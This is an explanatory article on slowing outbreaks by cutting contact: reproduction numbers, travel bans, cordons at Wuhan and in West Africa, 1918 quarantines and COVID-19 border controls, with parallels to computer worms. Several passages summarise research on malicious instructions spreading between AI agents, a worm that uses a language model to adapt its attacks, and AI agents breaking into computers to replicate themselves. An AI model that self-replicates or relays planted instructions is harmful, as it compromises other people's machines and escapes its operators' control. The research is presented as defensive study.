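# Cutting connectivity to contain outbreaks, computer worms and self-replicating AI

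## How does cutting contact slow or stop something that copies itself?

Infectious diseases and computer worms spread by copying themselves from one host (a person, computer or other device) to another. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. A self-replicating AI would spread in a similar way, by installing working copies of itself on other machines, where those copies could do the same. All three depend on contact. A virus needs a susceptible person nearby, a worm needs a network path to a vulnerable machine, and a self-replicating AI would need both a network path and a machine powerful enough to run it.

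Cutting contact is a much older defence than vaccination, and it requires little knowledge of what is spreading. Moore, Shannon and colleagues argue in *Internet Quarantine* that engineers can recognise and block a worm's traffic long before they understand the flaw it exploits, let alone repair it.

### Inside a population, or between populations

Some measures cut contact inside a population that already has the infection. Isolation separates hosts known to be infected, while quarantine separates hosts that may have been exposed but are not known to be infected. Public health agencies use this distinction, and the US health department (HHS) explains it on its page *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?* Closing schools or banning gatherings reduces contact among everyone, infected or not. Epidemiologists call all of these non-pharmaceutical interventions, meaning measures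 against an epidemic other than drugs and vaccines.

Computer security specialists use these medical terms loosely. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft for internet providers to disconnect infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Charney called this quarantine, but in medicine it would be isolation because the computers are already infected.

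Other measures cut movement between populations but leave contact within each one alone. A cordon is a guarded line around an area that stops or screens everyone who tries to cross it. Travel bans apply the same principle at a national border. For machines, the extreme case is the air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside world. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a draft definition that rules out wireless links as well as cables, so data crosses only when a person carries it on a device.

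Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, which reduces contact within a company and puts a border around each segment. *Layering Network Security Through Segmentation* (2022), a US government infographic, recommends such a border between office computers and the systems that run industrial equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Segment Networks and Deploy* (2019) describes the purpose as blocking lateral movement, the spread of an intruder or program from one machine to others inside the same network.

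Reducing contact within a population slows an infection's growth there and can make it shrink, but reducing traffic out of a growing outbreak usually only delays the start of growth elsewhere.

### The reproduction number and its threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. It is the product of three quantities:

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

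Someone who meets ten people a day, has a 5% chance of infecting each, and stays infectious for five days infects 2.5 others on average, which is an R of 2.5. Each generation of infections is larger than the last when R is above 1, and the outbreak shrinks and eventually dies out when R is below 1.

Removing a share x of the contacts, with the rest as risky as before, reduces R to R(1 − x), which is below 1 when x is greater than 1 − 1/R. For an R of 2.5, the threshold is 60%. That R is realistic for a new respiratory virus. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) reports peer-reviewed estimates of 2.3 to 2.6 for COVID-19 in China before the restrictions of 23 January 2020. Estimates in preprints at the time ranged from 3.9 to 6.2, and at 6.2 the necessary cut is 84%. R depends on how the hosts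 live as well as on the virus. On the cruise ship Diamond Princess, the median estimate was 12.1 two days into quarantine and 0.35 eleven days later.

A cut too small to bring R below 1 still slows growth. If R is 2.5 and each generation of infections takes five days, a single case leads to about 60,000 new cases in the twelfth generation, two months later. With 40% of contacts removed, R falls to 1.5 and the twelfth generation has about 130 new cases. The outbreak is still growing, though, and will eventually reach 60,000 new cases per generation if nothing else changes.

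The same calculation works for software, provided it counts the full infectious period. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an attack that passes malicious instructions between AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act with some independence. With five contacts per cycle and a success rate of 0.40 to 0.84 per contact, depending on the model attacked, R is 2.0 to 4.2 for a single cycle. Cutting contacts by 50% to 76% would be enough if infections lasted only one cycle. When operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts twenty cycles on average. The paper gives an R of 21 to 32 for that case, which raises the necessary cut to 95% to 97%.

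Worms are generally in this position. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that a machine infected by Slammer, the fastest worm on record when it appeared in 2003, infected about seven others a minute. If machines stayed infected for an hour and kept up that pace, R would be 420 and the threshold 99.8%. *Internet Quarantine* concludes that worms infect machines orders of magnitude faster than older computer viruses did, while people clean machines about as fast as before, and that this undermines most earlier work on thresholds.

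The remaining way to lower R is to shorten the infectious period. Moore and colleagues simulated this for Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001. Each simulated copy probed ten random internet addresses a second. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so a copy needed about twenty minutes to find one. R therefore equals 1 when the infectious period is about twenty minutes. When the simulated defence cut off every infected machine in less time than that, the worm reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in a day. With slower reactions, it kept spreading.

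A loss on one factor can also cancel a gain on another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) treats the outbreak threshold among AI trading agents as the number of agents each one reaches times the chance of infecting each. Making agents ten times harder to infect achieves nothing if every message reaches ten times as many of them. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the comparison crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

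R is an average, and hosts differ greatly in how many others they infect. Biggerstaff and colleagues cite an estimate from Shenzhen in which 8.9% of COVID-19 cases caused 80% of infections. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of personal AI assistants whose users exchange documents, a chain of infection stops at any assistant that does not retain the attack or does not pass it on, while the longest chains reached eight hand-overs. The 60% cut in the example therefore applies when the cut is spread evenly over all contacts. A cut aimed at the most infectious hosts can be much smaller, if responders can identify those hosts in time.

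R may also depend on how many infected hosts there already are. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a population of AI agents that break into computers to set up more agents. If each agent works alone, the population grows only when additions outpace losses, which is the ordinary threshold of R = 1. If the agents collaborate, larger groups succeed more often, so populations below a critical size die out and those above it grow, even if no single agent becomes more capable. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a quantitative prediction. If it holds, cutting communication among the agents could bring R below 1 even with every path to new machines still open.

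### How much time a traffic cut buys

Doubling time is the time in which the number of infected hosts doubles during early growth. Suppose that infections in one country double every T days and that a fixed share of infected people travels to a second country. Infected arrivals then double every T days too. A travel restriction that stops a share x of them lets 1 − x through, but the outbreak behind the border keeps doubling. Arrivals are back at their old level after a delay D, at which growth has made up for the restriction:

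2^(D/T) = 1/(1 − x), and therefore D = T × log₂(1/(1 − x))

Halving the traffic adds a delay of exactly one doubling time. A 90% cut adds about 3.3 doubling times and a 99% cut about 6.6, because each tenfold reduction adds the same delay. The table applies the formula to an epidemic that doubles every three days and to the measured early growth of the two worms.

| Traffic stopped | Doublings gained | Epidemic (3 days) | Code Red (37 minutes) | Slammer (8.5 seconds) |
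|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 days | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 days | 2 hours | 28 seconds |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20 days | 4 hours | 56 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 | 30 days | 6 hours | 85 seconds |

Detailed simulations give much the same picture. In *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, with an R of 1.5, the median delay before the epidemic spreads to another country is 57 days with 400 travellers a day, 66 days with 100 and 83 days with ten. Each halving of travel therefore adds roughly five days. *Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza* finds that halving travel between two cities adds between 1.5 and 7 days. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) derive the same logarithmic rule and test it in a model of 3,362 regions linked by real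 air traffic. They find that the 40% drop in travel to and from Mexico during the 2009 influenza pandemic delayed the first imported case elsewhere by less than three days on average, and that a 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks.

The growth rate at the source affects the delay more than the number of travellers does. In the first of those simulations, with 400 travellers a day, lowering R from 3.5 to 1.5 adds 40 days to the median delay, raising it from 17 days to 57. Removing 97.5% of the travellers adds 26 days.

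One of the formula's two assumptions is that the outbreak at the source keeps growing exponentially. *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2* points out that once control measures flatten that outbreak, a constant rate of infected arrivals may be a better description. Cutting traffic then causes a much longer delay. If one infected traveller arrives per week, a 90% cut lengthens the average wait for an arrival to ten weeks, whereas the same cut would add only ten days if infections at the source doubled every three days. If R at the source is below 1, only a limited number of infected travellers will ever leave, so strict border controls may keep all of them out.

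The other assumption is that no infections are already spreading in the place being protected. After the first few arrivals, local transmission becomes the main source of new cases, and a border closure has no effect on it. In *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics*, Anzai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) estimated that reduced travel after the closure of Wuhan prevented 70.4% of exported COVID-19 cases. With their doubling time of 4.95 days, the formula gives a delay of almost nine days, but they estimated that a major epidemic in Japan was delayed by two days at most. They put the number of untraced cases already in the country at six, which made an epidemic more likely than not in every scenario they tried.

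Their model also shows that a single imported case often fails to start an epidemic, because many infected people infect nobody. With an R of 2.2, their equation gives a chain of infections started by one case a 59% chance of dying out by luck. With six separate cases, the chance that all the chains die out is about 4%. Border controls may therefore prevent an epidemic if they let in only one case, but they probably only delay it if they let in six.

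Bajardi and colleagues generalize this with a second reproduction number, which counts the new populations that each infected population infects. If this number is below 1, the outbreak stays where it began. In their model of the airline network, it falls below 1 only if traffic cuts are extreme or the disease is barely contagious, because a few heavily connected airports still link the rest. In *Internet Quarantine*, leaks caused a similar problem. Filters at the hundred best-connected internet providers left 0.3% of paths open, and a worm probing 60 times a second still reached a tenth of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the filters went up.

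### What a delay is worth

A delay by itself prevents no infections. The same epidemic arrives later, grows at the same rate and reaches the same size. The delay is useful only for what people finish in the meantime, so its value depends on how the time gained compares with the time the remedy takes.

Cutting travel is unlikely to delay an outbreak long enough to develop a new vaccine. If cases double every three days, they double twenty times in two months, so a delay of that length requires stopping all but about one in a million infected travellers. Bajardi and colleagues judged two weeks too short to develop and distribute an influenza vaccine, but long enough to strengthen surveillance and move resources into place. That may be enough if it leads to contact tracing, which means finding and separating the people an infected person has met, because tracing can lower R at home. Anzai and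 colleagues estimated that reduced travel lowered the risk of a major epidemic in Japan by 37 percentage points if R was 1.5 and half of all contacts were traced and isolated. If R was 3.7 and only a tenth of contacts were traced, the same reduction in travel lowered the risk by one point.

The remedy for a worm is a patch, but it works only once owners install it, and how soon they do has little to do with how fast programmers write it. Most Code Red victims took sixteen days to close the hole, while a 99% cut would have gained only four hours. Slammer used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm appeared.

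A patch also helps less if the attacker can switch to another flaw. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that runs a downloadable language model on the machines it has taken over and works out a separate attack for each target. It spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices by exploiting common weaknesses. Patching the one flaw a conventional worm depends on stops its spread, but against this kind of worm, defenders would have to use the delay from cutting contact to close every weakness it can find.

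## Does sealing off the place where an outbreak starts stop it from spreading?

At 10 a.m. on 23 January 2020, the Chinese government stopped all transport into and out of Wuhan, the city of 11 million people where COVID-19 first appeared. It closed the rest of Hubei province a day later. This was probably the largest cordon in history by population, and it is one of the best documented, because phone and airline data show how many people travelled and case reports show where the virus turned up.

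### Wuhan: a cordon after the virus had left

Most of the people who were going to leave Wuhan for the Lunar New Year had already gone when the city was closed off. In *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) counted 4.3 million departures between 11 January and the closure. In 2017 and 2018, an average of 5.2 million people left in the fifteen days before the holiday. On the day of the closure, 59 other Chinese cities reported their first case, more than on any other day. The virus reached 262 cities within 28 days, while the 2009 influenza pandemic took 132 days to reach as many.

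In *The effect of travel restrictions*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) simulated the effect of the Wuhan cordon. Their model divided about 200 countries into more than 3,200 local populations, each built around a transport hub and linked to the others using real flight and ground travel data. They estimated an R of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days by fitting the model to the known number of infected travellers reaching other countries. In the simulation, the cordon delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by about three days and made no noticeable difference inside Wuhan.

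The delay was short because the infection was already growing elsewhere. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that on 22 January, the day before the closure, there were about 118,000 infections in Wuhan and 7,500 in the rest of mainland China. With a doubling time of 4.2 days, those 7,500 would grow to 118,000 in about seventeen days, even if nobody else left Wuhan.

Tian and colleagues reached almost the same figure without simulating the epidemic. They compared when the virus arrived in different cities, adjusting for each city's population, location and number of travellers from Wuhan. Cities that the virus reached after the closure got it 2.91 days later than the earlier pattern predicted.

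Other countries benefited more, because about 86% of the infected travellers they received from mainland China had come from Wuhan. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that the cordon reduced infected arrivals from mainland China by 77% in early February. The number rose again as the outbreaks in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities grew.

Anzai and colleagues used a simpler method to estimate that reduced travel prevented 70% of exported cases. They extended the growth curve of cases diagnosed abroad, which predicted 321 cases between 28 January and 6 February. Countries reported 95, a difference of 226 cases (confidence interval 86 to 449). Anzai and colleagues attributed the whole difference to reduced travel, so their estimate would also count any effect of the epidemic slowing inside China. Even so, they estimated that reduced travel delayed the epidemic in Japan by only two days, or less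 than one day if R was 2.2 or higher.

Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated further cuts in travel between mainland China and other countries, with and without a fall in transmission inside China. The table gives the number of imported cases per day in other countries by 1 March 2020.

| Transmission inside China | Travel cut by 40% | Travel cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| 25% lower | 26 | 5 |
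| 50% lower | under 10 | under 10 |

Cutting transmission by 25% and travel by 40% leads to fewer exported cases than a 90% travel cut alone, even though each infected person would still infect about 1.9 others on average. The difference widens every week because only lower transmission slows the epidemic's growth. Alone, the 90% travel cut delayed the epidemic in mainland China by no more than two weeks.

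### What the measures inside Chinese cities added

A three-day delay cannot explain why the epidemic in China shrank in February 2020. On the day Wuhan was closed, the government also declared the highest level of health emergency. All 342 cities that Tian and colleagues studied closed schools and isolated suspected and confirmed patients. Of these cities, 220 also banned gatherings and closed entertainment venues, and 136 suspended buses and underground trains. Tian and colleagues estimate that R fell from 3.15 to 0.04 once these measures were almost fully in place.

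They then used their model to separate the cordon from the emergency measures, counting the confirmed cases outside Wuhan by 19 February:

| Scenario | Confirmed cases outside Wuhan |
|---|---|
| Neither | 744,000 |
| Cordon only | 202,000 |
| Emergency measures only | 199,000 |
| Both | 28,000 (reported: 29,839) |

Tian and colleagues estimate a much larger effect from the cordon than Chinazzi and colleagues, who found only about 10% fewer infections outside Wuhan by the end of January. Part of the gap arises because Tian and colleagues' estimate is for a later date, and the closure also stopped the return traffic after the holiday, which averaged 6.7 million departures from Wuhan in earlier years. But a fall from 744,000 to 202,000 cases corresponds to about eight days of growth, well above the 2.91-day delay that Tian and colleagues measured. Their figure for the cordon alone therefore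 probably overstates its effect.

In either case, with the cordon alone, the epidemic outside Wuhan would still have been growing on 19 February. The emergency measures could end it because they brought R below 1, and the epidemic was smaller when they began because of the cordon.

Comparisons between cities support this, although less firmly. Cities that acted before finding their first case reported an average of 13 cases in the first week of their outbreak, compared with 21 in cities that acted later. Suspending local transport and closing entertainment venues was associated with fewer cases. Tian and colleagues found no such association for the travel bans that other cities imposed after Wuhan's, perhaps because the virus had already arrived. They could not assess patient isolation this way because every city did it.

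### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died, so it should be easier to contain than a respiratory virus. On 1 August 2014, the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone agreed to seal off the forest region where their borders meet, which then had more than 70% of known cases. Guinea's quarantine zone covered about 20,000 square kilometres. A zone that size has a perimeter of at least 500 kilometres, and people in the region routinely crossed the borders on footpaths to trade and visit relatives. The decision also came after Ebola had reached all three capitals.

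On 20 August, the Liberian government tried a cordon on a much smaller area. Police and soldiers closed West Point, a crowded township on a peninsula in the capital, Monrovia, a few days after residents had looted an Ebola holding centre there. The closure came without warning, and food prices rose. Residents rioted, security forces fired on the crowd, and a fifteen-year-old boy died of his wounds. Some people bribed their way out. The government had planned to keep West Point closed for 21 days but reopened it after ten.

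Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez (2014), in *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number of the 2014 West Africa Ebola Outbreak*, examined whether such measures slowed transmission. They fitted a series of exponential curves to the case counts up to 8 September and looked for changes in the growth rate. In Liberia and Guinea, the effective reproduction number (R) rose around the time the governments imposed quarantines by force. A cordon could plausibly raise R if frightened families hide their sick or people crowd together to get food.

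The data are not enough to show that the forced quarantines raised R. Ebola was reaching densely populated cities at the same time, which would raise R with or without a quarantine. The analysis used national totals, so it could not compare closed areas with open ones. Health workers were also overwhelmed, so case counts in those months depended partly on how many patients they could find and test, and a change in reporting can look like a change in transmission. The result is evidence that the quarantines did not quickly reduce transmission, but only weak evidence that they increased it.

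That autumn, Mawah, a Liberian village of about 800 people, agreed to a quarantine after local health officials discussed it with village leaders and addressed residents' concerns. The authorities supplied the village while the quarantine lasted, and the outbreak ended in October without the violence of West Point. One village is weak evidence, particularly since an outbreak in a small place may end by itself. But people who have food and have agreed to a quarantine have less reason to slip out, so enforcing it takes fewer guards.

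Koinadugu, a remote district in northern Sierra Leone, used a cordon to keep Ebola out rather than to contain it. Local leaders restricted travel into and out of the district. It stayed free of the disease until October 2014, almost five months after the country's first confirmed case and longer than any other district. Then the virus got in and spread through remote villages. A barrier has to hold every week for as long as the epidemic outside continues. If the chance that an infected person gets through is 5% a week, the chance of at least one breach within twenty weeks is 64%.

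### The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The virus had been spreading for weeks, and health workers had lost time by testing for a more common type. It had also reached Uganda, where two people who had travelled from the DRC tested positive in Kampala on 15 and 16 May, according to *Epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), in which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

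On 23 May, the Congolese government tried to restrict movement at the source by suspending commercial flights to Bunia, the capital of the worst-affected province, Ituri. It admitted only medical and humanitarian planes, then reopened the airport ten days later. The Citizen's *Congo re-opens airport at centre of Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that some residents said the closure had cut them off from critical supplies. On 6 June, the government restricted travel to and from Bunia again, according to NPR's *Ebola cases rise in Congo, as government revives travel restrictions* (2026). The epidemic kept spreading within the country, from 29 health zones in three provinces on 11 June to 69 zones in eight provinces by 2 December.

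Other countries restricted entry within days. From 18 May, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, the longest incubation period of the disease. By 28 May, fifteen countries had some form of restriction (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). Uganda closed its border with the DRC on 27 May, with exceptions for cargo, security, humanitarian work and the outbreak response.

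All of this went against WHO's advice. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published on 22 May, recommended neither suspending flights nor refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. WHO asked the DRC and Uganda to screen everyone leaving, to stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad, and to provide food, water and money to people whose movements they restricted, much as Liberian officials had done in Mawah.

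Few infected people are known to have carried the virus beyond the DRC and Uganda. In June, doctors in France diagnosed it in a physician who had treated patients in the DRC. In October, two more travellers tested positive, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that both had passed through Uganda, although Uganda still had its border closed. By 17 November, neither Kenya nor Nigeria had found further cases, and both had begun the 42-day countdown before they can declare their outbreaks over.

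Governments tightened their rules again that autumn. Uganda barred travellers who had been in the DRC from passing through, and on 20 November it announced new limits on gatherings and cross-border travel in 34 districts. Since 3 November, everyone flying to the United States has had to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days. The rule covers US citizens, whom the earlier order exempted (James, 2026, *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US*).

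WHO renewed the state of emergency in November. The DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). In its updated recommendations, WHO still aimed to stop transmission at its source without interfering unnecessarily with flights. By 2 December, the totals were 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, with active transmission in 44 health zones, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

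### The case for travel bans against Ebola

CDC's *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), the August renewal of the US order, gives the reasons for a ban. An infected person can feel well for up to 21 days, so fever checks on arrival miss many infected passengers. Travellers from the region often change planes several times, which makes it hard to tell where they have been. A single infected passenger can also create a lot of work. The case in France required US authorities to trace and monitor Americans who might have been exposed. Health departments can monitor arrivals more closely when there are fewer of them.

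The case for cutting travel has grown stronger over the course of the epidemic. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose by about 90 a day between mid-July and early August, but by about 60 a day in the second half of November. Some later cases may be missing because of incomplete reporting, but exponential growth appears to have stopped, so a travel cut now gains much more time than it would have before.

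Uganda's experience offers some support for closing a border. The country had seven confirmed cases on the day of the closure and found thirteen more, the last on 21 June. It then stayed free of Ebola through the summer and autumn, while the Congolese total grew more than tenfold. However, fifteen of Uganda's twenty cases were imported and only five people caught the virus there, so R inside the country was about 0.25. Isolation and contact tracing were already stopping chains of infection, so a few more imported cases would probably not have started an epidemic. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026), which simulates an exporting and an importing country, likewise concludes that border measures ultimately protect a country only if local measures also keep R near or below 1.

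### The case against them

WHO's practical objection is that closing official crossings diverts people to unofficial ones, where nobody screens them or records their names. *Uganda closes its border with Congo* (Muhumuza, 2026) reports that the border between Uganda and the DRC is several hundred miles long and has many footpaths. A closure can therefore reduce the number of infected people who cross but make those who do harder to find. The two infected travellers who passed through Uganda in October show that infected people still got across the closed border.

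Restrictions can also weaken the response at the source, where it matters most. In June, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, expected protective equipment for health workers in Ituri to run out within days. Its *Ebola response faces critical supply shortages* (2026) attributes the delays to insecurity on the roads and to the closed borders with Uganda and Rwanda, where many of the supplies came from. Uganda's exemption for cargo and aid evidently did not prevent the delays. At least sixteen health workers had caught Ebola by then. If a closure means patients are isolated later, it raises R inside the DRC and leads to more infected people who might travel.

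The US order also treated travellers differently by nationality, although their risk of infection depends on exposure. Until November, it let US citizens return from the DRC while barring foreigners who had been to the same places. Several commenters on the rules asked CDC to assess travellers individually. CDC replied that this would distinguish them better but would be harder to carry out with its staff and resources, according to IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026). European countries mostly chose individual assessment. *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) finds that their policies converged on monitoring people according to their exposure and isolating them quickly if they fall ill. This suits Ebola because infected people do not pass it on before they have symptoms.

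The argument against travel bans with the widest consequences is that they may discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. A government that announces an outbreak helps every other country, but if they respond by banning its travellers, its country alone is harmed by the bans. The next government to find a suspicious cluster of deaths then has a reason to delay reporting it. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned in May that travel bans could discourage transparent reporting (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). The harm from late reporting could easily exceed the benefit of the bans. Confirmed cases in the DRC more than doubled in the four weeks before 9 August. At that pace, a government that conceals an outbreak for four weeks cancels the delay that other countries would gain by halving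 travel.

How often this happens is hard to measure, because successful concealment leaves no record. The 2026 epidemic provides no clear example, because the late start in the DRC came largely from using the wrong test, and Uganda kept reporting its cases after the bans began. But Uganda's experience does show how little a government may gain from openness. On a visit to Kampala in June, Tedros asked countries to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting transparently. Uganda contained its outbreak that summer, but the US entry ban still covered it in late November, along with South Sudan, which had had no confirmed cases.

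## Can travel restrictions and border closures keep an infection out?

Koinadugu, the district in Sierra Leone that stayed free of Ebola for almost five months, had an advantage over Wuhan because local leaders restricted travel before the virus arrived. A place that does this can avoid an epidemic without any distancing among its own people, as long as its border restrictions keep the infection out. Many communities tried this during the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920, when there was no vaccine to wait for.

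### Communities that shut themselves off in 1918

Ships brought pandemic influenza to Alaska, then a US territory with about 55,000 inhabitants, in October 1918. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses newspapers, archives and death certificates to reconstruct what happened in 14 of the territory's 42 local units. Eight of the 14 had no recorded deaths from influenza or pneumonia in the first wave, although sled roads, trails and railways connected them to infected towns. These eight posted armed guards at quarantine stations on the trails and turned travellers away or held them for more than five days. Fairbanks, the largest of the eight with about 3,500 people, kept its restrictions for 80 days, and Skagway for 110.

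Nome tried a weaker quarantine. The last steamship of the season arrived on 20 October, and the health officer released its passengers after three days because none had symptoms. But people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill. Deaths began in early November, and by early January influenza and pneumonia had killed 334 people in and around Nome, 8.5% of the population.

In *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006) looked for communities elsewhere in the United States that had largely escaped the deadly autumn wave. The most convincing examples used what they call protective sequestration, in which a healthy community forbids its members to leave, keeps visitors out and quarantines anyone it does admit. The naval base on Yerba Buena Island in San Francisco Bay, with about 6,000 people, had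 no cases during two months of sequestration. The mountain town of Gunnison, Colorado, also had none, while the surrounding county had two cases and one death. But Bryn Mawr College, ten miles from Philadelphia, sequestered its students for five weeks, and about a quarter of them still fell ill, though none died.

The sharpest contrast was between two neighbouring groups of islands in the South Pacific. American Samoa quarantined every arriving ship from 23 November 1918, and influenza did not reach it until 1920. Western Samoa had no such barrier and lost about a fifth of its population. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared these and other jurisdictions in the region:

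| Place | Travellers held | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | All, for 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | All, for 7 days | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | All, for 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | All, for 7 days | July 1921 | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic controls | about October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Only those with symptoms | 1918 | 52 |
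| Tahiti | Only those with symptoms | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 1918 | 220 |

Fiji and Tahiti made the same mistake as Nome. Influenza eventually reached the places that quarantined everyone, but fewer of their people died. The virus may have become milder by then, in which case the delay helped even without a vaccine. McLeod and colleagues consider this possible but found little data to support it. Differences in poverty, crowding and prior immunity may also have affected the death rates.

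The places that kept influenza out had few entrances, such as a harbour, a railway line or a handful of trails. They also had warning, and officials in Gunnison and on Yerba Buena followed the epidemic westward and closed before the first case. These places could manage without much traffic, which was easier for Gunnison's ranchers than for a trading city, and they could enforce the rules with armed guards or a naval chain of command. Slow transport helped too. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, an outbreak on board had often ended by the time a ship reached port, and authorities could keep ships at anchor. By 2009, however, commercial flights reached every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

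### New Zealand and Australia during COVID-19

New Zealand and Australia showed that a modern country with airports can still keep an infection out, though neither closed its border in time to stop the first cases. *Opening up safely* attributes Australia's nationwide lockdowns in early 2020 to the late border closure, which let the virus establish itself in many cities. New Zealand also had an outbreak from March to May 2020. Both countries therefore had to bring R below 1 at home before the border could protect them.

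After that, New Zealand relied mainly on border controls to keep the virus out. It admitted only citizens and residents and kept them in government-run quarantine for 14 days. It then went more than 100 days without community spread, according to *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*. In Australia, quarantine places were scarce, so many Australians who were abroad when the pandemic began could not get home.

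In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) in 193 countries and other sovereign jurisdictions. They identified five that clearly aimed to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. After adjusting for age, these five averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined, while the other 188 averaged 166.5 more than expected.

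Those figures stop before most of the five had let the virus in, so they could reflect deaths postponed rather than prevented. Australia began reopening in November 2021 and New Zealand in February 2022, after vaccinating most adults, and deaths then rose. Unnikrishanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Northern Territory*, estimate that this Australian territory of about 250,000 people had 193 excess deaths in 2022, more than twice the 82 deaths it recorded as COVID-19. But Boyd and colleagues cite a detailed study of New Zealand covering 2020 to 2023, which also found that the country did comparatively well. Most New Zealanders were first exposed to the virus after vaccination, so the delay saved lives that an equally long delay could not have saved in 1918. China's count ends too early to show whether deaths were prevented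 or only postponed, because the government kept its controls through most of 2022.

### Why one missed case can be enough

A place with no infections and no distancing is easy to infect. According to the equation that Anzai and colleagues used for Japan, each missed case has about a 41% chance of starting an epidemic if cases infect an average of 2.2 other people (an R of 2.2).

If 6,000 people arrive each week, roughly Australia's average during the closure, and 1% of them are infected, a border that stops 95% of infected arrivals lets three through every week. An epidemic then probably starts within a week or so. Stopping 95% would have been a failure for New Zealand but a good result for a country like Britain, where three more cases made little difference because there were already thousands.

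Australia's quarantine contained well over 95% of infected arrivals. In *COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems*, Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues (2022) estimated that the virus escaped from quarantine about six times per 100,000 arrivals. If 1% of arrivals were infected, quarantine contained about 99.4% of them, not counting leaks that nobody noticed. At 6,000 arrivals a week, that rate still implies a breach about every three weeks. Each breach had a 41% chance of causing an outbreak, which implies an outbreak about every seven weeks. The actual record was similar, with 14 breaches in the year to March 2021, nine of which led to further infections.

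Infections escape quarantine partly because it brings travellers into contact with workers and with each other. Of 14 known breaches in New Zealand between July 2020 and March 2021, six began with an infected quarantine worker and three with travellers who infected each other inside the facilities, according to *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19*. Longer stays help with travellers who are still incubating the virus. *Estimating the impact of control measures to prevent outbreaks of COVID-19* simulates one flight a day to New Zealand from an Australia with 74 new cases a day. If masks on the plane are the only precaution, an outbreak starts after a median of about ten weeks. A test before departure and 14 days of quarantine extend this to 4.9 years, and 21 days of quarantine make an outbreak very unlikely.

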